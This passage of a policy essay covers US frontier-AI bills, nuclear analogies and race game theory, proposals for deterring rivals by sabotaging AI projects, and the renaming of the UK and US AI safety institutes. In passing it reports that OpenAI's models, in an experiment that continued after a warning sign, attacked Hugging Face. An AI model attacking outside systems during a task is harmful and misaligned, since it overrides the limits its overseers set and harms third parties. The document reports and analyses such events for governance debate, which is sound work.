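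Putting the Commerce Department in charge would not guarantee openness either. Commerce issued the export controls that blocked access to new Anthropic models in June, as Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) notes, and officials cited national security to justify them. The LessWrong post *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* adds that the Commerce Secretary could appoint the official in charge without Senate confirmation, unlike the department's other under secretaries. An official appointed this way would find it hard to resist the Secretary.

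Another bill, from the Republican senator John Kennedy, proposed an off switch that private companies would control. The bill most like the approval process for medicines came from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would require developers of the most powerful models to submit them for government testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The Energy Department, which also maintains the country's nuclear weapons, would oversee the tests, so even this bill does not belong wholly to ordinary risk regulation or to security policy.

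Fidler and Kristoffersen (2026), in *A Warning for Frontier AI Model Governance*, welcome the activity in Congress but warn that "cybersecurity" can become a substitute for reasoning about hard policy choices. Because Mythos and the attack on Hugging Face both involved hacking, legislators may assume that a security agency should take charge and leave undecided how much risk to accept, who should audit the companies and how a company can appeal against a shutdown. The cybersecurity label also doesn't cover a model that helps someone make a pathogen, or one that gives a hospital bad advice.

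### Whether ordinary politics can move fast enough

None of these bills has become law. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act* lists Lieu's bill as in committee. On 16 September Kennedy asked the Senate to advance his bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. Rand Paul, a fellow Republican, objected (Touchberry 2026, *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul*). His objection is little evidence of how a vote would have gone. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) found that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and bills not passed by then will lapse.

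The main practical objection to ordinary regulation is that it may be too slow. Pachocki expects large jumps in capability within a few years, so a law that takes five years to pass could regulate models that nobody uses any more. American legislators introduced a bill to strengthen drug regulation in 1933, but Congress didn't pass the law until 1938, the year after a liquid medicine containing a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people. People who fear for human survival argue that nobody can rely on a disaster to prompt legislation if the first one might be irreversible.

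If ordinary politics needs a shock, security language may provide one without anyone dying. There is some evidence for this. Kelley (2026) reports in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that after the attack on Hugging Face, Representative Suhas Subramanyam pressed the committee to take up the bill in September and to add rules on containing models. Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were also negotiating a safety bill. According to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms*, unnamed sources said that the main motive was the resignation of Jacob Coxon, the Anthropic researcher who warned of human extinction. But Senate aides told Roll Call that the bill builds on an earlier one by Thune and Klobuchar, so Coxon may have revived an existing plan more than he inspired a new one.

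Alarm about AI has so far led to bills and negotiations but no federal statute, and it has also provoked opposition. President Trump called the warnings a "hoax", and House Speaker Mike Johnson said that companies "can self-police" and that a moratorium would make the United States lose its edge over China. Johnson was also making a security argument, but against regulation. A legislator who presents AI as a national security matter to pass an audit law may find opponents using the same framing to defeat it.

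Some states have meanwhile regulated advanced AI without a national emergency. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws that California, New York and Illinois have enacted on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for the most advanced AI. California's law, from September 2025, defines a catastrophic risk in almost the same terms as the FRONTIER Act, with the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion. A year earlier the governor, Gavin Newsom, had vetoed a stricter bill that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. California therefore addressed catastrophic risk fairly quickly through ordinary politics, but settled for disclosure. The FRONTIER Act would override state laws on AI development for three years, and has lost support among some safety advocates and Democrats as a result.

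An article in Lawfare argues that delay makes emergency politics likely. If the government does not use the warning from Mythos to prepare, a later jump in AI's abilities could leave officials to choose between cracking down on the new model and accepting it. The June order against Anthropic partly supports this argument, because officials had no established procedure for handling a dangerous model and used export controls instead. A law with published criteria and a right of appeal would have given them a procedure, even if it had led to the same suspension.

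## Do the lessons of the nuclear era fit AI?

American regulators can inspect a laboratory in California but not one in Shenzhen, so much of the argument about advanced AI is about how rival governments will behave. Writers who want a precedent usually choose nuclear weapons. The 2023 statement on extinction listed AI alongside nuclear war, and the congressional commission that wanted a Manhattan Project for AI took as its model the program that built the first atomic bomb. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history or theory to draw lessons for governing AI. These works draw on different parts of that history and theory, and their conclusions often conflict.

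### The borrowed ideas

A security dilemma arises when a state arms to protect itself, its neighbours arm in response because they are unsure of its intentions, and everyone ends up less safe. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the problem is worst when weapons for attack and for defence look alike. AI fits this description well. A model that finds flaws in software can help a bank repair its systems or help a spy break into them, and a rival can't tell from outside which use its owner intends.

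In an arms race, two states build up weapons in response to each other. Hatz found that scholars mostly reject this label for AI as a whole, because AI is used across the economy and is not a weapon system. Many do accept it for military AI. Stafford and colleagues, whom Hatz reviews, combined the security dilemma with the economics of patent races. In their model, competition is especially dangerous when competitors are closely matched, and spending on safety can raise the risk by encouraging developers to release immature systems sooner.

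Deterrence means dissuading a rival from acting by convincing it that it would lose more than it gained. In the Cold War it came to depend on mutual assured destruction, in which each superpower could survive a first strike with enough weapons left to destroy the attacker. The same theory has led to opposing proposals for AI. Baum and colleagues suggest that states threaten to retaliate against anyone who attacks their essential AI infrastructure, while Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) suggest that states threaten to attack such infrastructure themselves.

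Non-proliferation aims to stop dangerous technology from spreading, mainly by controlling the materials it requires. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most countries gave up the option of building nuclear weapons in exchange for access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise by the nuclear powers to pursue disarmament. Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" proposal copies this bargain. Participating states would regulate their own developers, share the benefits of AI widely and restrict other states' access to chips. Boudreaux and colleagues are less hopeful. They argue that the superpowers agreed to the treaty only after each had become vulnerable to the other and concluded that limiting the spread of weapons was in its own interest. They expect no similar basis for an AI agreement until the major powers agree on what stability would mean.

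Some of the 43 works draw on nuclear power rather than nuclear weapons, and their proposals are close to ordinary risk regulation. Wasil and colleagues want developers to show in advance that certain risks stay below a set level, as nuclear operators must. Trout draws on the special liability rules for nuclear accidents. Toby Ord, writing about the bomb itself, points out that Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project despite its extreme secrecy. He concludes that rival AI teams would stay close behind the leader and leave little time for safety work, which weakens Leopold Aschenbrenner's case for a long American lead that would provide that time.

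Hatz defends the analogy against critics who say that the technologies are too different. She argues that even without close similarity, a comparison can supply concepts, show what will not work or make a bold proposal thinkable. This is persuasive up to a point, but her method favours it. She selected works that set out to learn from the nuclear case, so people who think there is little to learn are probably under-represented. Even if a comparison helps a careful scholar, it can mislead a minister who takes from it only the idea of a race for a decisive weapon.

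### How the technologies differ

| | Nuclear weapons | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce materials | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Advanced chips |
| Ease of verification | Inspectors can measure material and count launchers | Inspectors can find large data centres but can't easily tell what the chips are computing |
| Ownership | States, from the beginning | Mostly private companies |
| Speed of spread | Nine states in about 80 years | Competitors often months behind, and anyone can copy a finished model |
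| Civilian use | A separate power industry | Often the same model as the military one |
| Visibility of use | Unmistakable | Easy to hide or to blame on someone else |

The comparison holds up best on scarce materials. A few companies dominate the supply of advanced chips, which gives governments something physical to control. But the number of chips needed for a given level of AI keeps falling as methods improve, whereas better engineering can't much change the amount of uranium needed for a bomb. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, has long treated 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough. Sastry and colleagues, who favour controlling chips, add that chips give off no radiation and are harder to detect than nuclear material, and that nothing in the nuclear world resembles the release of a trained model's weights. Unlike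 someone who stole a bomb, someone who stole a model could run as many copies as their hardware allowed.

Many of the works in Hatz's review express doubt that inspectors could verify an agreement on AI, since software is easy to hide and changes quickly. Mauricio Baker, who studied the successes and failures of nuclear verification, partly disagrees. He concluded that verifying an AI agreement could be made no harder than what inspectors have managed before, if governments focus on chips and develop the methods early. Those methods do not yet exist in a tested form.

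AI capabilities spread quickly, which is a strong reason to doubt that a decisive lead is possible. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. That figure is now old, and a small gap on a test can hide a larger one in practical work. Still, the Soviet Union took four years to match the first American bomb, and no American AI company has kept a lead that long.

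The biggest problem for deterrence is that AI attacks can be hard to trace, and a state has to know whom to punish. Hugging Face did not know at first that OpenAI's models had attacked it. OpenAI was willing to admit it, but a foreign government might not be.

The political setting differs too. Governments still disagree about whether AI could cause a disaster on the scale of Hiroshima, whereas everyone knew after the bombing what an atomic bomb could do. Even so, the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan of 1946 for international control of atomic energy.

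### A game with two states

Game theory, which many nuclear strategists used, can show how believing in a shared danger changes the incentive to race. Suppose two states each choose whether to race for advanced AI or hold back. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both hold back, each gets 3, and if both race, each gets 2. These numbers are invented, and at first only their order matters.

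| No shared danger | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A does better by racing whatever B does, getting 4 instead of 3 if B holds back and 2 instead of 1 if B races. B faces the same choice, so both race and get 2, although both would have got 3 by holding back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which a promise to hold back means little because each side gains by breaking it.

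Now suppose that racing by either state or both brings a 10% chance of a disaster that lowers each state's payoff by 20. This risk reduces each state's expected payoff by 2 (10% of 20) in every outcome except mutual restraint.

| Shared danger | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | −1, 2 |
| A races | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

If B holds back, A now does better to hold back as well, because 3 is more than 2. If B races, A should still race, because 0 is more than −1. Game theorists call this a stag hunt or an assurance game. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are each stable once both states expect it. Believing in a shared danger therefore gives a state reason to hold back if it trusts the other to do the same, but the belief doesn't create that trust.

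The game also shows how much trust a state would need. With these payoffs, A should hold back only if it thinks B is more than 50% likely to do the same. This threshold is 1 divided by the expected loss from disaster, so if the chance of disaster doubles to 20%, the expected loss rises to 4 and the threshold falls to 25%. A greater danger makes restraint easier, but in this game a state that is certain its rival will race should always race too, because the danger exists whatever it does.

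That last result depends on one racer being as dangerous as two. If a lone racer brought a 6% chance of disaster and two racers brought 14%, each state would do better to hold back, no matter what the other did. Someone who thinks every additional project makes a disaster more likely therefore has a reason to hold back even without trusting the other side.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), written for the RAND Corporation, presents a more general version. One of two countries is certain to develop AGI first and gets a benefit A, while the other gets B. If only one country accelerates by neglecting safety, the careful country's chance of being first is x, which is less than half. If either country accelerates, both suffer a harm c. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c, and a game of trust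 when it is smaller. That is, accelerating is always the better choice for each country if the added chance of coming first, multiplied by the added benefit of coming first, exceeds the shared harm.

They also let the countries choose again in every round until someone develops AGI. People who expect to deal with one another for a long time can often cooperate, because each can punish the other later for cheating. AGI would end this game, so the sooner the countries expect it, the less a future punishment matters. The approach of superintelligence may therefore not make governments more cooperative. It may convince them of the danger, but it also raises the value of cheating at the last moment.

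*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, sets out how likely disaster must be for restraint to become stable. The threshold is 10% if disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% exceeds both thresholds. But the result depends on what leaders value, and a president who thought defeat by China and human extinction were about equally intolerable might not use a ratio of nine or treat "winning" as a modest gain. The two governments would also have to agree about the danger, and neither has published an estimate.

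*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an older model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. They don't have the option of holding back, and choose only how careful to be. Each team has an ability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, ability minus safety, wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, there is a 30% chance of disaster. Each team also has a level of enmity towards the others, from 0 if it doesn't mind who wins to 1 if it sees a rival's success as being as bad as a disaster.

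Suppose that dropping all precautions helps a team as much as the largest possible advantage in ability, and that nobody knows how able any team is. At full enmity, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. If enmity between the two teams falls by half, both take full precautions and the chance falls to zero. These figures follow from the model's assumptions and are not predictions about real laboratories, but they suggest that hostility can matter as much as the technology. In the model's terms, a leader who describes a rival's success as the end of freedom is raising the enmity.

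Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that the risk of disaster rises when teams know each other's ability. In their example, it rises from 50% to about 67%, because a team that knows its rival is close behind cuts its precautions. Abraham and colleagues, however, think that countries need to share information to trust each other. The two claims are compatible if one separates knowing how good a rival's AI is from knowing whether the rival is keeping a promise. Ideally, an inspection system would reveal only whether the promise is being kept, but this is difficult when both kinds of knowledge depend on looking inside the same data centre.

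### Threatening to sabotage a rival

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed their form of deterrence in *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025. Schmidt had chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, which published the statement on extinction, and Alexandr Wang then ran Scale AI, which supplied data to AI developers. Their proposal combines the fears of the national security and survival camps. If a state were building superintelligence, its rivals would have good reason to stop the project whether the state kept or lost control of the system.

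Rival states could start with covert sabotage, then escalate to open cyberattacks, physical strikes on data centres and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. A government that expected this response would not bid for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. They think it would arise partly by itself, but that governments should make it more stable by agreeing on the steps of escalation, allowing inspections and building data centres away from cities.

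MAIM differs from mutual assured destruction, despite the similar name, because a state attacks preventively instead of waiting to retaliate. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows why waiting was tolerable in the nuclear case. Let π be the chance that a first strike disarms the enemy, D the damage if it fails, and I the loss incurred simply by attempting it. Striking first is worthwhile only if the gain from success is greater than (I + (1 − π)D)/π. If D is 100 and I is negligible, a strike with an even chance of success needs a gain of more than 100, while one with a 10% chance needs more than 900. Submarines and hardened silos kept the chance of success low, so both sides could wait. A state that expects its rival's AI to make retaliation impossible lacks that reason to wait. But that expectation may be wrong. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*,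 Wildeford and Delaney think that nuclear powers could probably protect enough of their weapons to strike back even at a country with superintelligence.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Khoja accept that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) differs from mutual assured destruction, and compare it instead with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. This comparison is better but less reassuring. David Abecassis notes in *Refining MAIM* (2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that the Stuxnet computer worm probably affected only 11% of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached. According to the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, Saddam Hussein started a larger and more secret nuclear programme after Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981.

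A state also has to notice a project before it can sabotage it. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that counting chips and data centres could mislead. American analysts might see China buying chips for an ordinary cloud service and order an unnecessary attack, or they might miss a new method that needs few chips. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a model that cost far less than its American equivalents. The Hugging Face incident adds to the doubt, because OpenAI's experiment continued after its staff had noticed a warning sign, and a foreign spy would normally know less than they did.

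Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor information makes any race for superintelligence dangerous, with or without their proposal. They are right that governments would spy and worry anyway, but a mistaken guess does more harm if a government has already committed to sabotage based on such guesses.

MAIM also needs a threshold at which a state should act. Hendrycks suggests fully automated AI research, in which thousands of AI systems design their successors without people. Abecassis objects that developers will approach this gradually, and that no single step will look like a reason to attack. Events since then support his objection. OpenAI now openly directs its research towards recursive self-improvement, but it would be hard to name the day when a rival should have objected.

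The reply is that deterrence can work with vague thresholds. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack without saying how destructive, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. This shows that a threat can work without specifying how much damage would trigger a response, but it is less clear that a vague threat can deter research that causes no damage until it succeeds.

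The third problem is escalation. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr argue in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025) that a government would lose its AI programme whether it gave in to the threat or defied it and was attacked, so it might as well defy it. Abecassis thinks that sabotage would only delay a determined state. In the war games he has seen, the United States and China sabotaged each other repeatedly and both kept making progress, though he admits that the sample is small. To deter such a state, a rival would have to threaten something worse than delay, which means threatening the kind of conflict that deterrence is supposed to prevent. Wildeford and Delaney add that China might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of a nuclear reply to its sabotage.

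Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat could still be useful if it slowed a rival down, forced it to spend money on protection and revealed its intentions. They also see it as a path to inspections, which few governments would accept without pressure. But *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that the arrangement could restrain the important governments only if they believed in it, and that it would probably be temporary because AI will need less and less hardware. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, add that laboratories would need enough security to keep out terrorists but little enough that rival states could still watch and sabotage them. An American government couldn't do this and also follow Aschenbrenner's advice to lock the laboratories down.

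MAIM is plausible as a warning, because some governments will think about sabotage if they come to believe that superintelligence confers total power. It is much weaker as a plan for stability, because it lacks most of the conditions that made nuclear deterrence bearable. Two RAND researchers who had criticised it have since suggested milder alternatives. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr) proposes mutual restraint and assurances in place of threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes keeping the part of Cold War strategy that let each side wait, by making the country's AI systems resilient enough that a rival would gain little by attacking them or by reaching AGI first.

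### The missile gap

States can also race because they misjudge each other. In 1957 the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental missile and launched the first satellite, and its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. In 1958 American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 100 of these missiles in 1960 and 500 by 1961 or 1962. An official estimate from early 1960 was lower but still 140 to 200 launchers by mid-1961. John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in his presidential campaign that year.

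In September 1961, using photographs from the new Corona satellites, the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The Soviet Union actually had about four operational missiles of this kind, fewer than the United States had.

The correction did not stop the build-up. The United States still deployed about 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Khrushchev, whose bluff had failed, sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba in 1962, partly to make up for his weakness. The Soviet Union then built missiles so fast that it passed the American total around 1970. The false estimate was one of several causes of the American build-up. The Air Force, which had produced some of the highest estimates, wanted the missiles anyway, as did its suppliers. In 1967 President Lyndon Johnson admitted that the country had been "building things we didn't need to build".

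The mistake was easy to make because the Soviet Union kept its bases secret and its leader wanted Americans to believe the worst. Satellites then let each side count the other's weapons. Satellites can also photograph an AI data centre, but they can't show whether the people inside are trying to build superintelligence or a better shopping assistant.

Western governments have also underestimated a rival's weapons programme. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly ran the world's largest biological weapons programme, which was much larger than they believed. Someone who thinks China is hiding a race for superintelligence can cite this case as fairly as a sceptic can cite the missile gap.

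### Is there a race?

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh anticipated much of the present dispute in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018). They distinguished the dangers of a real race from the dangers of talking about one. Such talk could discourage caution and cooperation even if no race existed, and it could help to start one. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh challenged the popular story that the United States and China are both sprinting towards a decisive superintelligence, arguing that there was little evidence that China was doing so. Schmid and colleagues (2025) preferred the term "innovation race" with geopolitical stakes to "arms race".

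These are partly disputes about the meaning of "race". American and Chinese companies plainly compete for customers, researchers and prestige, and the two governments compete over chips and military uses of AI. It is much less certain that both sides have the same finishing line. Lawfare argues that there isn't one, since military technologies have usually spread to other countries and given their inventors only a temporary advantage. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* compares the contest to a marathon in which countries try to spread AI through their economies, and warns that the US government is preparing for a sprint.

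Chinese policy fits the marathon better. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030, but it sets no date for superintelligence. The 2026 LessWrong post notes that Xi Jinping mentioned "loss of control" in a recent speech, though its author is unsure how much to make of this. Chinese companies are more ambitious than the plan. DeepSeek says that it wants to build AGI, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive named superintelligence as the goal. For years, American companies also talked about AGI while their government did not. A government can change its policy quickly, particularly if its rival announces that it is seeking "unchallenged" dominance.

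China's shortage of computing power is better documented than its intentions. In January 2026 Justin Lin, who then led the development of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the leading American ones within three to five years at 20% or less. He said American companies could devote vast computing power to research, while his own used most of what it had to serve customers. Lin had an interest in getting more chips, but few executives exaggerate their own weakness in public. The shortage makes a successful Chinese sprint less likely in the near future. But China may still be trying, and the shortage gives Beijing a reason to build its own chips as fast as it can.

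The American side of the race is easier to establish, because the White House has announced it. The situation may therefore be lopsided, with an American government that says it is racing, a Chinese government that mainly wants to spread AI through its economy and avoid dependence on foreigners, and companies in both countries that want to build the most capable systems they can. This is dangerous in the two-state game because, even if China had expected to hold back, its best choice would be to race if it thought the United States was certain to.

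The usual case for a race assumes that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states care above all about survival. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race would be self-defeating even if both assumptions were correct. A rival about to lose might start a war, developers in a hurry might lose control, and a government that won would hold enough power to threaten liberal democracy at home. The stronger the reason to race, the greater these dangers become. They conclude that the two rivals face a problem of trust rather than a prisoner's dilemma, and could cooperate. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, similarly use a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would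 make a crisis over Taiwan, where most of the world's advanced chips are made, more likely to end in war.

The argument works well against Aschenbrenner, who holds both assumptions. It has less force against officials who want ordinary commercial and military advantages from AI and don't expect superintelligence soon. They don't expect AI to become a decisive weapon, so they have little reason to fear a preventive war or make large concessions to avoid one. The argument also depends on leaders believing in the danger of losing control as firmly as they believe in the prize. President Trump wants American dominance in AI but dismisses the warnings. A leader who believes in the prize but not the danger is still in the first of the two games, where racing is always the better choice.

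## Does security framing push rights and ethics off the agenda?

A government that believes it is in a race, or that AI could end humanity, has less time and money for everything else. Rights advocates fear that it will drop its work on discrimination, surveillance and faulty benefit decisions. The displacement claim is that security and survival framings take attention, money or legal force away from rights and present harms. The critics' reasoning is easy to follow, but it takes evidence to show whether displacement has happened. People who make the claim may mean that the public worries less about present harms, that public bodies do less about them, or that the law protects people from them less, and any of these could be true without the others.

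### What headlines about extinction do to public concern

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, directly tested the claim about the public. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 different people between February and June 2024. Study 1 had 3,000 Americans, Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 had 4,800 Americans. The researchers preregistered all three, recording their hypotheses and methods before collecting the data so that they could not pick a convenient hypothesis afterwards.

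Participants in the treatment groups read five headlines, each with a few lines of opening text. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, a second about its immediate harms to society, and a third about its benefits. A control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' headlines would differ in subject but not in style.

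All participants then rated AI's existential risks, immediate harms and benefits. In Study 1, Hoes and Gilardi asked how capable AI was of causing each. They came to suspect that this question mixed up how likely an outcome was with how much it would matter, so in Study 2 they asked separately about each outcome's likelihood within ten years and its impact if it happened. In Study 3, they asked about capability, likelihood and impact.

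If talk of extinction distracts people, those who read about it should give immediate harms lower ratings. The table shows how much the extinction headlines changed the average rating. The figure in brackets is the P-value, adjusted because the researchers had registered 69 hypotheses and a few would otherwise have looked significant by luck. By convention, a result is statistically significant if this figure is below 0.05.

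| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks, 1 to 5 | +0.28 (under 0.01) | | +0.25 (0.01) |
| The same, 1 to 10 | | | +0.31 (0.25) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms, 1 to 5 | +0.18 (under 0.01) | | +0.12 (0.22) |
| The same, 1 to 10 | | | +0.14 (0.56) |
| Likelihood of immediate harms, 1 to 10 | | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
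| Impact of immediate harms, 1 to 10 | | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential risks. Ratings of immediate harms rose in six of the seven comparisons, though only the rise in Study 1 was significant. Participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that immediate harms were more likely. They rated the impact of the two about equally.

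The exception is the drop of 0.42 in Study 2, which just missed significance. People who had read about extinction thought that immediate harms would matter less if they happened, as the displacement claim predicts. Study 3 did not replicate this result. Its unadjusted P-value of 0.45 implies a confidence interval from a fall of about 0.2 to a rise of about 0.4, so a drop as large as the one in Study 2 is unlikely among the people it sampled. But those people were all American, while half of the participants in Study 2 were British. Participants in Study 3 also rated every statement, whereas those in Study 2 rated only one of each kind. The drop was probably due to chance, but nobody has rerun the experiment in Britain.

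These results are evidence against the idea that a frightening headline makes people forget about bias or job losses. They are less informative about displacement as critics usually mean it, because a participant can give every risk a higher score, while a minister who spends more on one problem has to get the money from somewhere else. Hoes and Gilardi also asked some participants to rank the risks, which is closer to a minister's choice, but their published test of the distraction hypothesis relies on the ratings.

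Participants in the experiments also read five headlines once, which is very different from receiving briefings for three years. The experiments studied the general public, but the people with the power to set AI policy and regulators' budgets, whom securitisation theory calls the enabling audience, are mostly ministers, legislators and senior officials. These officials could neglect present harms even if voters' concern never changed. All the alarming headlines were about threats to humanity, and none of the treatments presented AI as a contest with China, so the experiments leave the national security half of the claim untested.

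### Two institutes change their names

Critics of security framing often cite what happened to Britain's AI Safety Institute. The government founded it in November 2023, at the end of the first international AI Safety Summit, to test the most advanced models. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* gave it a remit ranging from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI altogether.

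The institute did some work on bias. AI Safety Institute (2024) describes an experiment in which its researchers invented teenagers with different interests and family backgrounds and had a language model recommend careers for them. When the model was told that a teenager who liked French and history had affluent parents, it recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time. When it was told that the same teenager had less affluent parents, it did so 13% of the time and usually recommended becoming a historian. The researchers tested career advice because it could affect how much a real person later earns.

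On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the UK's AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It would concentrate on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would set up a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office. Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. Neither assurance fits the institute's 2023 remit or the experiment with the teenagers.

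Kyle was partly right, however, because the narrowing had begun before the name changed. The AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report*, from May 2024, gave test results on cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, safeguards, and autonomous systems, but not on effects on society, although the institute still listed those among its areas of evaluation that November. Even the 2024 account of the bias experiments ended with a plan to concentrate on psychological effects and on what people come to believe. Bias was probably already a small part of the institute's work by early 2025, and the announcement made the narrower focus a rule.

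Kyle (2025) gave a better defence ten days later, in a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee. He wrote that other parts of his department were dealing with bias, through a grant scheme called the Fairness Innovation Challenge and work on AI assurance, which means checking that AI systems are trustworthy. If so, the government divided the work without abandoning any of it. Specialists in cyberattacks and biology may well be the wrong people to study discrimination.

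The difference in funding makes the defence less convincing. The government offered up to £400,000 in total when it opened the Fairness Innovation Challenge in 2023. The AI Security Institute reports funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. The comparison is partly unfair because Britain also has equality and data protection regulators, which deal with discrimination and misuse of personal data in every industry. But a grant scheme of that size can't replace a government laboratory with early access to the leading models, because outside researchers can't test whether an unreleased model gives poorer children worse advice.

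Critics made this complaint at the time. UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* quotes one who said the government risked failing to address a range of harms it had promised to tackle through the institute. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) focused on the UK institute's partnership with the Defence Ministry's laboratory, which it took as a sign that the government was turning towards military and intelligence uses of AI.

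### Security, growth or Washington?

In the British case, an institution dropped a subject connected with rights while adopting the language of security. Showing that this language caused the change is much harder, because the government had at least two other motives.

One influence was economic growth. The title of the press release promised to "unleash growth", and the same release announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services. A government courting AI companies has a reason to avoid arguments with them over whether their products are biased. The other influence was the government's relationship with the United States. Kyle spoke three days after the American vice president, JD Vance, had told a summit in Paris that worrying about safety would not win the future of AI. The Trump administration also regarded much of the work on bias and misinformation as censorship.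 That may explain why the announcement disclaimed any interest in freedom of speech, even though few people had thought the institute was policing it. No published document shows that Washington asked for the change, so American influence is a guess based on the timing and wording.

Later events make the guess more plausible. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute has no legal power to make companies hand over their models. They cite a Politico report that in September 2026 the White House asked the leading American laboratories to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews. The institute got its access back after 17 days. Because it depends so heavily on American goodwill, it has good reason to avoid subjects that annoy the White House, though an incident in 2026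 can't prove what ministers were thinking in 2025.

In June 2025 the American government renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping "safety" from the name without adding "security". In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". He was accusing his predecessors of using security as a pretext for regulation, which is close to the opposite of what rights advocates fear.

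Lutnick did keep some security work. The centre tests models for risks he called demonstrable, such as help with cyberattacks and with biological or chemical weapons, and it looks for hidden weaknesses in rival countries' AI systems. It is also meant to resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics*, describes the change as a move away from long-term risk and public accountability towards innovation, speed and global competitiveness. On this account, concerns about extinction and concerns about discrimination both lost priority to the same goals.

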